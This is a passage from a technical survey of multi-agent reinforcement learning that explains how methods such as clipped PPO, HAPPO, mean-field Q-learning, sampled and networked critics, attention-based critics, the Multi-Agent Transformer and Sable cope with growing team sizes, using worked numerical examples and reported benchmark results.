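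The experiments support that reading. On StarCraft maps, a clipping range of 0.1 gave steady improvement, while ranges of 0.5 and 1.0 soon led to plateaus, especially with 10 and 27 agents. For those larger teams, Sun and colleagues prefer values such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03. With a range of 0.01, teams of five and eight improved too slowly. Clipping also doesn't strictly limit the ratios. With a range of 0.1, some still went above 1.2 after many passes over the same data.

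### Updating one agent at a time

The robots can easily solve the corridor problem if they take turns updating their policies. Robot 1 raises its probability of entering from 0.2 to 0.6. Robot 2 then evaluates its options against robot 1's new policy, finds that waiting is better, and lowers its own probability to 0. The team's reward rises from 0.28 to 0.6, and one more round raises it to 1.

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a general method in which agents update one after another. In the paper's example, two agents draw numbers from normal distributions with means of −0.25 and 0.25 and standard deviations of 1, and the team's reward is the product of the two numbers. If both agents update at once and take the largest step their own limits allow, the means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls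 from −0.06 to −0.56. If agent 2 instead updates after agent 1, in response to agent 1's new mean, the means become 0.75 and 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

Their practical algorithm, heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO), works like this:

1. The team collects a batch of experience with its current policies, and a critic estimates the advantage $A(s,\mathbf{a})$ of each joint action taken.
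2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent makes an ordinary PPO update using $A$.
4. The algorithm multiplies $A$ by that agent's ratio of new to old probability for the action it took. Joint actions that the first agent now favours count for more.
5. The next agent updates using the reweighted advantage, the algorithm multiplies in its ratio too, and so on through the team.

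The guarantee comes from splitting the team's advantage into one term per agent, as in credit assignment. Agents update in turn, each maximising its own term minus a penalty for large policy changes, given the updates already made. An agent can always get zero by leaving its policy unchanged, so the maximum is never negative, and the team's return never falls. If every update order has some chance of being used, the joint policies approach Nash equilibria.

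This guarantee is better than what simultaneous updates offer, but it doesn't rule out a poor equilibrium, such as both agents playing B in the penalty game. It also applies to an idealised algorithm that knows the exact advantage of every joint action in every state. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later showed that HAPPO's clipped objective also fits a general framework with such guarantees, but a real run still estimates that objective from samples.

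### The product of ratios

Team size matters again when agents learn from samples. The agent in position $m$ learns from an advantage weighted by the product of $m-1$ ratios, so Zhao and Li's variance formula applies to this weight. If each ratio has a variance of 0.04, which corresponds to typical changes of 20%, the weight's variance is 0.42 for the tenth agent, 3.6 for the fortieth and 48 for the hundredth.

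Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, measured the effect on MAMuJoCo's simulated robots. They scaled the advantage to a standard deviation of 1 for the first agent to update. For later agents, its variance reached about 100 with eight agents and exceeded a million in a 17-agent humanoid. HAPPO shuffles the update order every round, so the high variance affects all the agents.

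They cap the accumulated product at 1. This keeps the variance bounded however many agents come first, but it biases the estimate because the cap ignores increases in the probability of good joint actions. They prove that the method still approaches a Nash equilibrium. The capped version did best overall on nine MAMuJoCo tasks and avoided the instability that HAPPO showed with 27 StarCraft units.

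*Order Matters* (2023) proposes another agent-by-agent method with its own correction for agents that have already updated. Zhao and Li instead recommend avoiding the product by having each agent's ratio cover only its own policy. They prove that, before any policy has changed, an agent gets the same average gradient whether information about its teammates enters through the ratio or through the advantage. As the policies change, the gradient becomes noisier when that information enters through the ratio. In a game with 20 agents, its variance was up to nine times as high. Their analysis concerns methods that optimise one joint ratio for all agents, so it doesn't settle whether HAPPO, which treats the earlier agents' ratios as fixed weights, has the same problem.

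Sun and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but they may reflect step size more than which ratio is better. Clipping the joint ratio beat clipping separate ratios on maps with 10 and 27 agents, with the same clipping values used for both. A joint range of 0.1 limits how much the whole team's policy can change, whereas separate ranges of 0.1 let the joint policy of 27 agents change much more.

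### Keeping other good actions available

Smaller or better-ordered steps don't help an agent that has already stopped trying the action it now needs. Jo and colleagues show this with a one-step game for two agents. At first, the joint actions (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C) earn 8, 7 and 6. After the learners have converged, they swap the rewards for (A, A) and (C, C), which makes (C, C) the best choice. QMIX failed to find the best joint action both before and after the swap, and WQMIX did not switch to (C, C) after it.

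Successive Sub-value Q-learning (S2Q) keeps a ranked list of good joint actions. One value function learns the best joint action. A second learns from the same targets but with the value of that action pushed down, so its maximum is the second-best action, and a third finds the third-best in the same way. During training, the team picks one of these value functions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/T)$, where $Q$ is the estimated value of its best action and $T$ is a temperature. With values of 8, 7 and 6 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the team keeps trying all three actions, the estimates change when the rewards change, and the main value function soon moves to (C, C).

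On six hard StarCraft maps, S2Q won 73% of its games on average, compared with 44% for QMIX. Removing parts of the method showed where the gain came from:

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| S2Q | 73% |
| Always acts on the main value function | 55% |
| Picks a value function at random | 48% |
| Agents pick value functions independently | 46% |
| QMIX | 44% |

The alternatives therefore help only if the whole team tries the same one at the same time, which requires communication during training but not afterwards. S2Q also needs more computation and memory, and it can only return to actions on its short list. Keeping three alternatives to the best action worked less well than keeping two. The matrix game is a stand-in for ordinary training, because the researchers changed the rewards themselves. In ordinary training the rewards stay fixed, and the apparent optimum moves as estimates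 and teammates improve. On one StarCraft map, the preferred action changed from moving away to attacking as the units became better fighters.

### When independent PPO works

Given all this, independent PPO ought to do badly, and it often doesn't. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested it on 16 StarCraft maps. It beat QMIX on three difficult ones, and it matched or beat the results then available for MAPPO, despite MAPPO's centralised critic. These are median win rates after 10 million steps:

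| Map | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% |
| 3m | 100% | 100% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100% | 100% |

Sun and colleagues found that independent PPO and MAPPO performed about equally on four maps once they set the clipping range according to team size. This fits the earlier point that accurate centralised and decentralised critics give the same gradient on average. Independent PPO's early lead over MAPPO probably reflected tuning more than any advantage of ignoring teammates, but it still shows that a centralised critic wasn't necessary.

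Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested independent PPO without clipping on six maps. It did poorly on all of them, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for the lack of clipping. They suggest that clipping blocks the occasional update that would be disastrous for the team.

The task matters too. Independent PPO also settled on the safe but poor choice in a matrix game, so it has no general protection against relative overgeneralisation. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that StarCraft units can coordinate over several steps, so they seldom have to make a risky move at the same instant. For example, a unit that sees its teammates attack can join in a moment later.

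Sharing one network among all agents, as the standard versions do, suits similar units but can work badly when agents need different roles. In a game described by Kuba, Chen and colleagues, the first half of the team must choose one action and the second half the other, or the reverse. If all $n$ agents share a policy and nothing in their input tells them apart, the best they can do is $2/2^n$ of the optimum, which is 0.2% with ten agents. Adding an index number to each agent's input removes this obstacle.

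On MAMuJoCo, HAPPO and HATRPO, which update agents one at a time, beat independent PPO and MAPPO in every scenario, and the gap widened as the number of agents grew. But independent PPO and MAPPO shared one network across agents that control different body parts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simultaneous updates. Le and Ta gave every agent its own network under all methods. With 27 identical StarCraft units, MAPPO, which updates all the agents at once, did slightly better than their sequential method.

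## Replacing many agents with an average or with neighbours

A robot choosing an aisle needs to know how crowded each aisle is, but usually not which robots are there. If each robot in a fleet of forty has five possible moves, the other 39 can combine their moves in about $1.8 \times 10^{27}$ ways. If only the number of robots making each move matters, 123,410 cases remain. The mean-field approximation builds on this simplification by replacing the individual effects of many agents with the effect of their average or distribution. It assumes that agents are interchangeable, so that swapping two of them changes nothing, and that each has little effect on the rest.

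Another simplification is to ignore agents that are too far away to matter. With either simplification, what an agent has to learn no longer grows exponentially with the number of agents in the whole team.

### The mean-field Q-function

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from $Q_i(s, \mathbf{a})$, agent $i$'s Q-value for a joint action, and simplify it in three steps:

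1. They assume that the Q-value is an average of pairwise terms, one for each agent $k$ in the set of neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$:

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_i|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_i} Q_i(s, a_i, a_k).$$

2. They write each action as a list of zeros with a single one, so that "go forward" might be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The neighbours' average action $\bar{a}_i$ then gives the proportion of them making each move.
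3. They treat each neighbour's action as the average plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so their first-order effects cancel and only a small remainder is left:

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) \approx Q_i(s, a_i, \bar{a}_i).$$

The input to this function stays the same size whatever the number of neighbours. With a fixed list of moves, the third step need not lose anything, because an average of pairwise values depends only on how many neighbours make each move. The loss comes from assuming that the neighbours are interchangeable. Suppose one of robot 3's four neighbours goes forward and three wait. Robot 3 should give way if the moving robot is coming head-on down the aisle, but can carry on if it is following behind. The average action is the same in both cases.

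Training is ordinary Q-learning with $\bar{a}_i$ as an extra input. Each agent's policy depends on the average action, which depends on everyone's policies, so the algorithm computes the average from the previous policies, updates the policies in response, and repeats. Yang and colleagues prove that this converges to a Nash equilibrium, assuming that every one-step game met in training has an equilibrium that is either best for everyone or a saddle point. This is a strong assumption, but learning converged without it in their experiments.

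In one experiment, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team scores $x e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}$, where $x$ is the total. With 100 agents, the two mean-field methods and four other methods all did well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, only the mean-field methods learned. However, the task also gets harder with more agents. The best total is about 445, and 100 agents choosing at random average a total of 450. A thousand random agents average 4,500, where the score is practically zero, so the other methods may have failed partly because they had no useful reward to learn from.

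In battles between two armies of 64 agents, mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning, and the ranking of methods was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents. However, mean-field actor-critic lost to independent Q-learning, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered as well as the averaging.

### Teams and self-interested agents

In mean-field control, the agents form a team, and a planner chooses the policy that gives the highest average reward, taking into account that the policy changes the population's distribution. In a mean-field game, the agents are self-interested, and each takes the distribution as given. Wu, Lauriere and colleagues (2025), in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*, define the game's equilibrium as a policy $\pi$ and a sequence of distributions $\mu$ such that $\pi$ is a best response to $\mu$, and $\mu$ is what results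 when everyone follows $\pi$.

The two versions can give different answers. Suppose a long aisle always takes 40 steps, and a short one takes $40x$ steps, where $x$ is the proportion of robots using it. The short aisle is never slower, so robots that each minimise their own travel time all take it, and every trip takes 40 steps. A planner would send half the robots each way, which gives trips of 20 and 40 steps, or 30 on average. With $n$ robots in total, each robot in the short aisle adds only $40/n$ steps to its own trip, but it adds the same delay to the trip of every other robot there. A designer who rewards each robot for its own speed should therefore expect the 40-step average.

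### How the error depends on n

The mean-field solution assumes infinitely many agents, so that chance variations cancel out and the distribution is predictable. In a real team it fluctuates. If each robot picks the short aisle with probability 0.5, the proportion that ends up there has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$:

| Agents | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Standard deviation of the proportion |
|---|---|---|
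| 8 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Under suitable conditions, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents make it ten times smaller. With eight robots, the error may be too large for the approximation to be useful.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, work out what else the error depends on. They take the equilibrium policy for an infinite population, give it to n real agents, and ask how much one agent could gain by deviating. For a game of $H$ steps, this gain is at most of the order of

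$$\frac{H^2\,(L^H-1)}{(L-1)\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{or } \frac{H^3}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ if } L = 1.$$

$L$ limits how much a difference between two population distributions can grow from one step to the next. If we ignore the constants, keeping the gain below 1 in a ten-step game takes a million agents when $L = 1$ and about ten billion when $L = 2$.

### When small imbalances grow

Those numbers are upper bounds, but Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which the approximation does fail. The agents start on the left or the right at random, and later moves depend on how the population is split. The infinite-population solution predicts an even split at every second step. With n agents, the first split is off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the game's rules then magnify this imbalance about fivefold every two steps until all the agents are on the same side. With 10,000 agents, an initial imbalance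 of 0.01 becomes 0.05 and then 0.25, so the prediction is useless after about six steps. With a million agents, this takes only about three steps longer.

Unless n is at least of the order of $2^H$, the loss in this game grows in proportion to $H$. This threshold is about a million agents for 20 steps and $10^{15}$ for 50. The proof suggests that a different policy for the same game, one that doesn't change over time, would have only a small average loss per step.

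The exponential growth disappears if the distribution affects only the agents' rewards and not where they go next. For games without a fixed end, Yardim and colleagues prove an error bound of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt{n}$ if the dynamics never magnify differences. Guaranteeing a small error still takes many agents, because the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ is 1,000 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and a million when $\gamma = 0.99$. If the dynamics can magnify differences, the error may shrink only as $n^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going from 100 agents to 10,000 would then halve the error, whereas the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate would make it ten times smaller.

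Averaging over the agents doesn't always make the computation easy. Finding a mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, like finding a Nash equilibrium among individual players. In games without a fixed end, even finding a distribution of agents that stays constant under a given policy can be PPAD-complete. Efficient algorithms exist for special cases, such as games where the distribution doesn't affect movement and agents receive lower rewards in crowded places.

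### Differing agents and common shocks

Real fleets often contain several kinds of robot. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) sorts the players into groups and gives every member of a group the same strategy. The number of groups involves a trade-off. With few groups, quite different agents share a strategy. With many, each group is small and its average is noisy: 100 agents in ten equal groups have only ten members each, for which $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.32 rather than 0.10. (A new group that joins later also changes the population that the others learned to respond to.)

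Averaging doesn't remove shocks that hit all agents at once. If a power cut closes the short aisle half of the time, the proportion of robots in it will jump between zero and some higher value, however many robots there are. Without such shocks, the population's path can be predicted from its starting distribution, so an agent's policy can depend on only its own state and the time. If such shocks are possible, the agent also needs to know what has happened to the population.

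Wu and colleagues therefore train policies that take the population's current distribution and the whole history of shocks as inputs. If a shock either happens or doesn't at each step, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps and over a billion after thirty, so they use a neural network to generalise across them. Their method converged better than earlier algorithms on seven standard problems.

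### Learning from a neighbourhood

A traffic signal mainly affects the next few junctions, so the average traffic across a whole city is of little use in controlling it. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, place the agents on a graph, with links between agents that directly affect each other. An agent's next state depends on its own action, its current state and its neighbours' current states. Each agent chooses its action based on its own state, and the team's reward is the average of the agents' local rewards.

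In this model, an effect crosses at most one link per step. Anything that happens more than $\kappa$ links away takes at least $\kappa+1$ steps to arrive, and by then the discount factor has reduced its importance by $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$. Agent $i$'s Q-value therefore changes by at most

$$\frac{\bar{r}}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}$$

when the states and actions outside its $\kappa$-link neighbourhood change, where $\bar{r}$ is the largest local reward. Qu and colleagues train a critic for each agent that ignores everything outside this neighbourhood, and use these critics to improve the policies. They prove that the result comes close to a point where no small change to the policies would help, with an error that shrinks exponentially as $\kappa$ grows. Such a point may still be only a local optimum.

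Discounting alone gives a rather weak guarantee. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020), a follow-up, shows that influence fades faster if each pair of agents interacts weakly enough and each agent has few enough neighbours. The factor per link then falls from $\gamma$ to $\rho\gamma$, with $\rho$ below 1. This table uses $\gamma = 0.9$, a largest reward of 1 and hence a largest possible return of 10:

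| Links included | Junctions on a street grid | Largest error, discounting alone | Largest error, $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 61 | 5.3 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 221 | 3.1 | 0.0003 |

The neighbourhood has to stay small because the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with the number of agents in it. If each junction has two states and two actions, 13 junctions have $4^{13}$, or about 67 million, combinations. Considering only nearby agents is therefore practical when interactions are weak or each agent has very few neighbours, as along a single road.

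Modelling neighbours individually, unlike averaging them, preserves which robot is taking which action, so a robot can tell an oncoming neighbour from one behind it. But a shared workstation would make all the robots in its queue neighbours of one another, and each neighbourhood would soon include most of the fleet.

### Learning from a random sample

An agent can limit itself to looking at a few of the others, even when all the agents affect one another. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) studies a team with one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and n local agents. A local agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on the global agent's state. The reward is a term for the global agent plus the average of the local agents' rewards.

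Even a mean-field method needs a great deal of data here, because it has to learn a value for every way of distributing the agents over the possible states and actions. If a local agent has ten combinations of state and action, a thousand agents require a table of the order of $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ entries. The sampling method works as follows:

1. In training, the algorithm picks k of the local agents, ignores the rest, and learns Q-values for this smaller team from a simulator.
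2. In use, the dispatcher draws k local agents at random at each step and acts as if they were the whole team.
3. Each local agent draws k − 1 others at random and chooses its own action in the same way.

With k = 7, the table has about $10^7$ entries for each state and action of the dispatcher. This also shrinks the joint state space, whose size remains exponential in n under V-learning.

The gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most

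$$\frac{\tilde{r}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{n-k+1}{2nk}\,\ln(\cdot)} + \frac{4}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the largest reward and the logarithm covers the numbers of states and actions, k and the discount factor. The gap shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$, and a larger team doesn't make it worse. Anand and colleagues suggest letting k grow with the logarithm of n, which keeps the computation small but reduces the error very slowly. For a thousand agents, k is about 7 and $1/\sqrt{k}$ is 0.38. For a million agents, k is about 14 and $1/\sqrt{k}$ is 0.27.

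The constants are also large. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and k = 100, the bound is greater than the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. In the paper's experiments, policies steadily improved as k approached n, and training was much faster than with the full mean-field method.

Anand and colleagues' method can handle different types of agent by treating the type as part of an agent's state, although each new type makes the table larger. A follow-up, *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses graphons, functions that describe how strongly each pair of agents interacts. The original model has no direct interactions between local agents, so it doesn't cover robots that block each other's way.

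### Hundreds of households in a simulated economy

Markets are a natural place to test mean-field ideas because buyers and workers mostly respond to prices and wages, not to particular people. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) simulates an economy based on the real business cycle (RBC) model from macroeconomics. Each household decides how much of its wealth to consume and how much to work. Households affect each other only through their average capital and average labour, which determine wages and interest rates. Each household is rewarded for its own consumption and leisure, so this is a game, not a team task.

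All the households share one network and learn independently. The researchers compared a simulation of 20 identical households with the Krusell–Smith model, a well-known economic model that economists solve with a mean-field method. In both, total capital in one period was an almost perfectly linear function of total capital in the previous period, and poor households consumed a much larger share of their wealth than rich ones. The Gini index of wealth, which is 0 when everyone has the same, was 0.18 in the run they show and 0.25 in the Krusell–Smith model. The simulation's index ranged from about 0.17 to 0.4 during training, so the match on inequality is loose.

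The Krusell–Smith economy has common shocks because its technology switches between good and bad states for everyone. Each household observes the current technology and the average capital, which was enough to reproduce the main patterns without a full record of past shocks.

Gabriele and colleagues then trained 10 to 500 identical households, and 9 to 529 households with different productivities. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and encourages varied actions, earned about the same reward at every size. TD3 and DDPG, which also reuse stored experience, became unstable with many households. PPO learned slowly but improved as the population grew. Training 529 households with SAC took about two hours on one CPU and roughly 50 million steps. There is no general proof that independent learners reach a mean-field equilibrium in such games, so these results don't show that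 the same approach would work in other economies.

### One policy per type, up to 1,000 agents

Agents are easier still to train when they interact only through a shared, limited resource. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) trains controllers for buildings with solar panels and batteries. Each controller tries to minimise its building's electricity bill, and together the buildings must keep their average use of the grid below a limit $c$.

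Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' method requires separability, meaning that each agent acts on its own state, no agent's action changes another agent's state, and the total reward and total resource use are sums over the agents. Robots that draw on the same charging supply could meet these conditions, but robots that share aisles do not. They also rule out traffic congestion, where one vehicle slows others.

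The buildings coordinate through a variable $\lambda$ that acts like a price on grid use. In training, each building's reward is its usual reward minus $\lambda$ times its grid use, and the policy observes $\lambda$, which varies between 0 and 15. It therefore learns how to behave at any price. Once the policies are in use, building $i$ adjusts its own price according to its grid use $e_i$:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i + \alpha\left(e_i - \tfrac{c}{n}\right)\right).$$

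It then moves $\lambda_i$ part of the way towards the average price of its neighbours in a communication network. In a test with seven buildings, the limit was about 47 kWh, so each building's equal share was 6.7 kWh. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a building that uses 10 kWh raises its price by 0.033.

The exchange between neighbours is essential because some buildings need more than an equal share. Two of the seven buildings had double the demand of the others. Without the exchange, their prices rose to the maximum of 15, and the group met the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. With the exchange, the prices converged, the group stayed below the limit and postponed demand did not keep growing. The cost was within 0.1% of that of a central controller with perfect information. Training with fixed prices was much less reliable. Only 7 of 414 combinations of this price and a second one for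 postponed demand gave a workable policy.

The researchers trained two policies, one for normal demand and one for double demand, in under 27 minutes total. They ran the same policies with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 buildings without retraining. Running time grew linearly with the number of buildings, and the buildings' prices converged at every size. The researchers compared the method with the central controller for only seven buildings, so the extra cost of decentralised control with 1,000 buildings is unknown.

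## Neural networks that process many agents at once

The battery controllers could run in 1,000 buildings because buildings of the same type shared one network, which took no other building's state as input. Agents in most teams have to respond to each other, so at least one network needs information about many of them at once. The faster that network's size, memory use and running time grow with the number of agents, the smaller the team has to be.

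### One network for every agent

With parameter sharing, one network learns from every agent's experience. In a fleet of forty robots, a shared network gets forty examples from each simulation step, whereas a robot's own network would get one. The forty examples are less informative than forty independent ones because robots on the same floor have overlapping experiences. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) notes that the larger batches can make training faster and more stable when agents interact in simple ways.

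*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on a StarCraft map with 25 identical marines. MAPPO, with one shared network, won 100% of its games, while HAPPO, with 25 separate networks, won 0.6%. The paper attributes the gap to the shared network having 25 times as many examples to learn from, but that is probably only part of the explanation. HAPPO also multiplies up to 24 ratios together, and Le and Ta's sequential method worked with 27 marines on separate networks once it capped that product.

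Agents that share a policy must choose actions with the same probabilities when they receive the same input. This is why a shared policy did so badly in the game from Kuba and colleagues where half the team has to act differently from the other half. Sharing also works poorly when agents differ. In a simulated cheetah, for instance, training on the thigh's experience can make the foot's controller worse.

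The usual remedy is to add an identifier to each agent's observation. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a one-hot code, so the third of four agents would get (0, 0, 1, 0) as extra inputs. *HyperMARL* (2024) presents evidence that feeding identifiers and observations into one network worsens gradient interference, in which an update that helps one agent harms another. It instead uses a hypernetwork, which takes an agent's identifier and outputs the weights of that agent's policy network. The agents share the hypernetwork but can still behave very differently. This method matched or beat both full sharing and fully separate networks.

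Designers can also share weights only among robots of one type. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) places this between full sharing and separate policies, and proposes a hypernetwork that takes a robot's capabilities as input and generates new weights at every step. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the hypernetwork's trouble on one task to these constant weight changes, because small fluctuations in its output can change the robot's behaviour.

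The main problem with sharing one policy may be gradient dilution rather than interference. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied tasks whose phases each need a different behaviour. As the number of phases grew, separate policies kept their performance and a single shared policy fell behind. Larger networks didn't close the gap, and neither did methods that remove conflicts between gradients. The paper attributes the gap to dilution. If $M$ behaviours need updates of equal size in unrelated directions, the average update has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{M}$ with each of them, which is 0.71 for two behaviours and 0.22 for twenty. The measured values were 0.675 and 0.195. If the same holds for agents, which the paper didn't test, the performance lost by sharing a policy depends on the number of distinct roles, so forty robots in two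 roles would be an easy case.

### Critics that take in the whole team

The simplest centralised critic joins all the agents' observations into one long list. If each agent observes 30 numbers and the critic's first layer has 512 units, that layer needs 61,440 weights for four agents and 614,400 for forty.

The order of the list also doesn't matter when the robots are interchangeable. Swapping robots 3 and 5 in the list changes the critic's input but not the situation in the warehouse. Ten robots can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and the critic has to learn from data that every order has the same value.

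Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, tested a critic of this kind on simulated robots with a few agents each, and it did worse than one built from individual values. They suspect that their plain network was too limited to pick out patterns of coordination from such a large input, and don't blame centralisation itself.

Symmetric pooling solves the problem of order. The critic passes each observation through the same small network $\phi$, averages the results, and passes the average through another network $\rho$:

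$$V(\mathbf{o}) = \rho\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(o_i)\right).$$

The average is the same whatever order the agents are in, and the number of parameters doesn't depend on how many agents there are. This resembles the mean-field approximation, except that $\phi$ can learn which features to average. But every agent still gets equal weight, so in a fleet of forty robots, the one about to cause a collision has a weight of only 1/40.

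Attention lets the weights vary. From each agent's observation, the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each a list of $d$ numbers. Agent $i$'s output is a weighted average of the values:

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}.$$

If an attention layer compares robot 3 with three others and the scaled scores are 2, 0 and 0, softmax converts them to weights of 79%, 11% and 11%. The highest-scoring robot might be the one approaching head-on down the aisle. Reordering the agents reorders the outputs in the same way without changing their values.

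The price is a weight for every pair of agents, which makes $n^2$ in total. The last column below assumes that training stores the weights for 8,192 steps of experience at four bytes each:

| Agents | Weights per step | Memory for one set of attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3 MB |
| 40 | 1,600 | 52 MB |
| 512 | 262,144 | 8.6 GB |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 34 GB |

A network usually computes several sets of attention weights. Attention therefore needs little memory for a warehouse fleet, but its weights quickly fill a processor's memory when there are a thousand agents. If each agent attended to the last ten steps of every agent's history, there would be ten times as many weights.

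### Choosing actions one agent at a time

The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which Wen and colleagues introduced, uses attention to choose the team's actions in sequence, much as a language model writes one word after another:

1. An encoder takes in all n observations and produces one vector per agent. It also serves as the critic, since its training target is the team's future reward.
2. A decoder receives a start symbol and the encoder's vectors, and chooses the first agent's action.
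3. The decoder takes that action as a new input and chooses the second agent's action, and so on through the team.

The joint policy is

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \prod_{m=1}^{n} \pi(a_m \mid o_1,\dots,o_n,\ a_1,\dots,a_{m-1}).$$

If two robots at a crossing each toss a coin to choose a move, they succeed half the time. The decoder can pick robot 1's move at random and then give robot 2 the opposite one, so they succeed every time. Like HAPPO, the approach relies on splitting the team's advantage into one term per agent, but it doesn't have to update the agents in turn. During training the actions are already recorded, so the decoder can process all the agents in parallel, with a mask that hides later agents' actions from earlier agents. When the agents act, the decoder has to produce the n actions one after another.

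The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the order of the agents is a design choice, because earlier agents influence later ones. Wen and colleagues argue that training approaches a Nash equilibrium, but their argument requires a new order at every iteration.

These are some of their win rates on StarCraft maps. MAT-Dec keeps the encoder as a critic but lets each agent choose its action by itself:

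| Map | Units in the team | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 91% | 83% | 88% |
| MMM2 | 10 | 94% | 91% | 82% |
| 25m | 25 | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 100% | 95% | 93% |

Wen and colleagues credit the decoder for MAT's lead over MAT-Dec. But MAT's agents also act on everyone's observations, while the agents in the other two columns act only on their own observations, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the actions of agents earlier in the order from the benefit of seeing more.

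### Sable's running summary

Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Sable*, address two limits of MAT: its memory use grows with $n^2$, and it considers only the current step. They replace attention with retention, a mechanism from language modelling that leaves out the division by the sum of all the scores. Each earlier entry $m$ in a sequence then contributes $(q_s \cdot k_m)\,v_m$ to the output for entry $s$, multiplied by a decay factor $\kappa^{s-m}$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The query $q_s$ appears in every term, so it can move outside the sum, and what remains is a summary that the network can update one entry at a time:

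$$h_s = \kappa\, h_{s-1} + k_s^{\top} v_s, \qquad \text{output}_s = q_s\, h_s.$$

If keys and values have 64 numbers each, $h_s$ is a $64 \times 64$ table of 4,096 numbers, however many agents have contributed to it. Sable's decoder passes this summary from agent to agent within a step and then on to the next step, and Sable resets it when an episode ends.

Updating one entry at a time would make training slow, so Sable splits the sequence into chunks, processes the entries within each chunk in parallel, and passes the summary to the next chunk. With 1,024 agents in chunks of 32, each step needs $32 \times 32^2 = 32{,}768$ weights, compared with over a million for attention. If the chunk size stays fixed, memory grows linearly with the number of agents.

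Mahjoub and colleagues compared Sable with six other methods on 45 tasks in six environments. Sable did best on 34 tasks and MAT on three. With 512 agents, Sable processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as MAT. On Connector, where agents must cross a crowded grid, Sable scored 0.85 with 3 agents and 0.69 with 23, while the best rival's score dropped from 0.83 to 0.26. In StarCraft battles with random teams, however, Sable was slightly ahead with 5 units (1.70 against 1.67) but clearly behind with 20 (1.11 against 1.32). Variants of soft actor-critic scored highest on all five simulated robots, though they made about 15 times as many network updates for the same experience.

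Like MAT, Sable uses all the agents' observations whenever it acts, so it is not decentralised. A warehouse fleet would need a central controller or constant communication to run it. Access to all the observations gives Sable an advantage over MAPPO and independent PPO, whose agents act on their own observations. In a large warehouse with eight robots, MAT scored 11.3 and Sable 9.1, while neither MAPPO nor independent PPO scored above 5.8.

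Sable's better scores came from using a longer history, not from retention itself, because a version that considered only the current step did about as well as MAT. Retention makes it computationally practical to use that history and to handle large teams.

### What the runs with 1,024 agents tested
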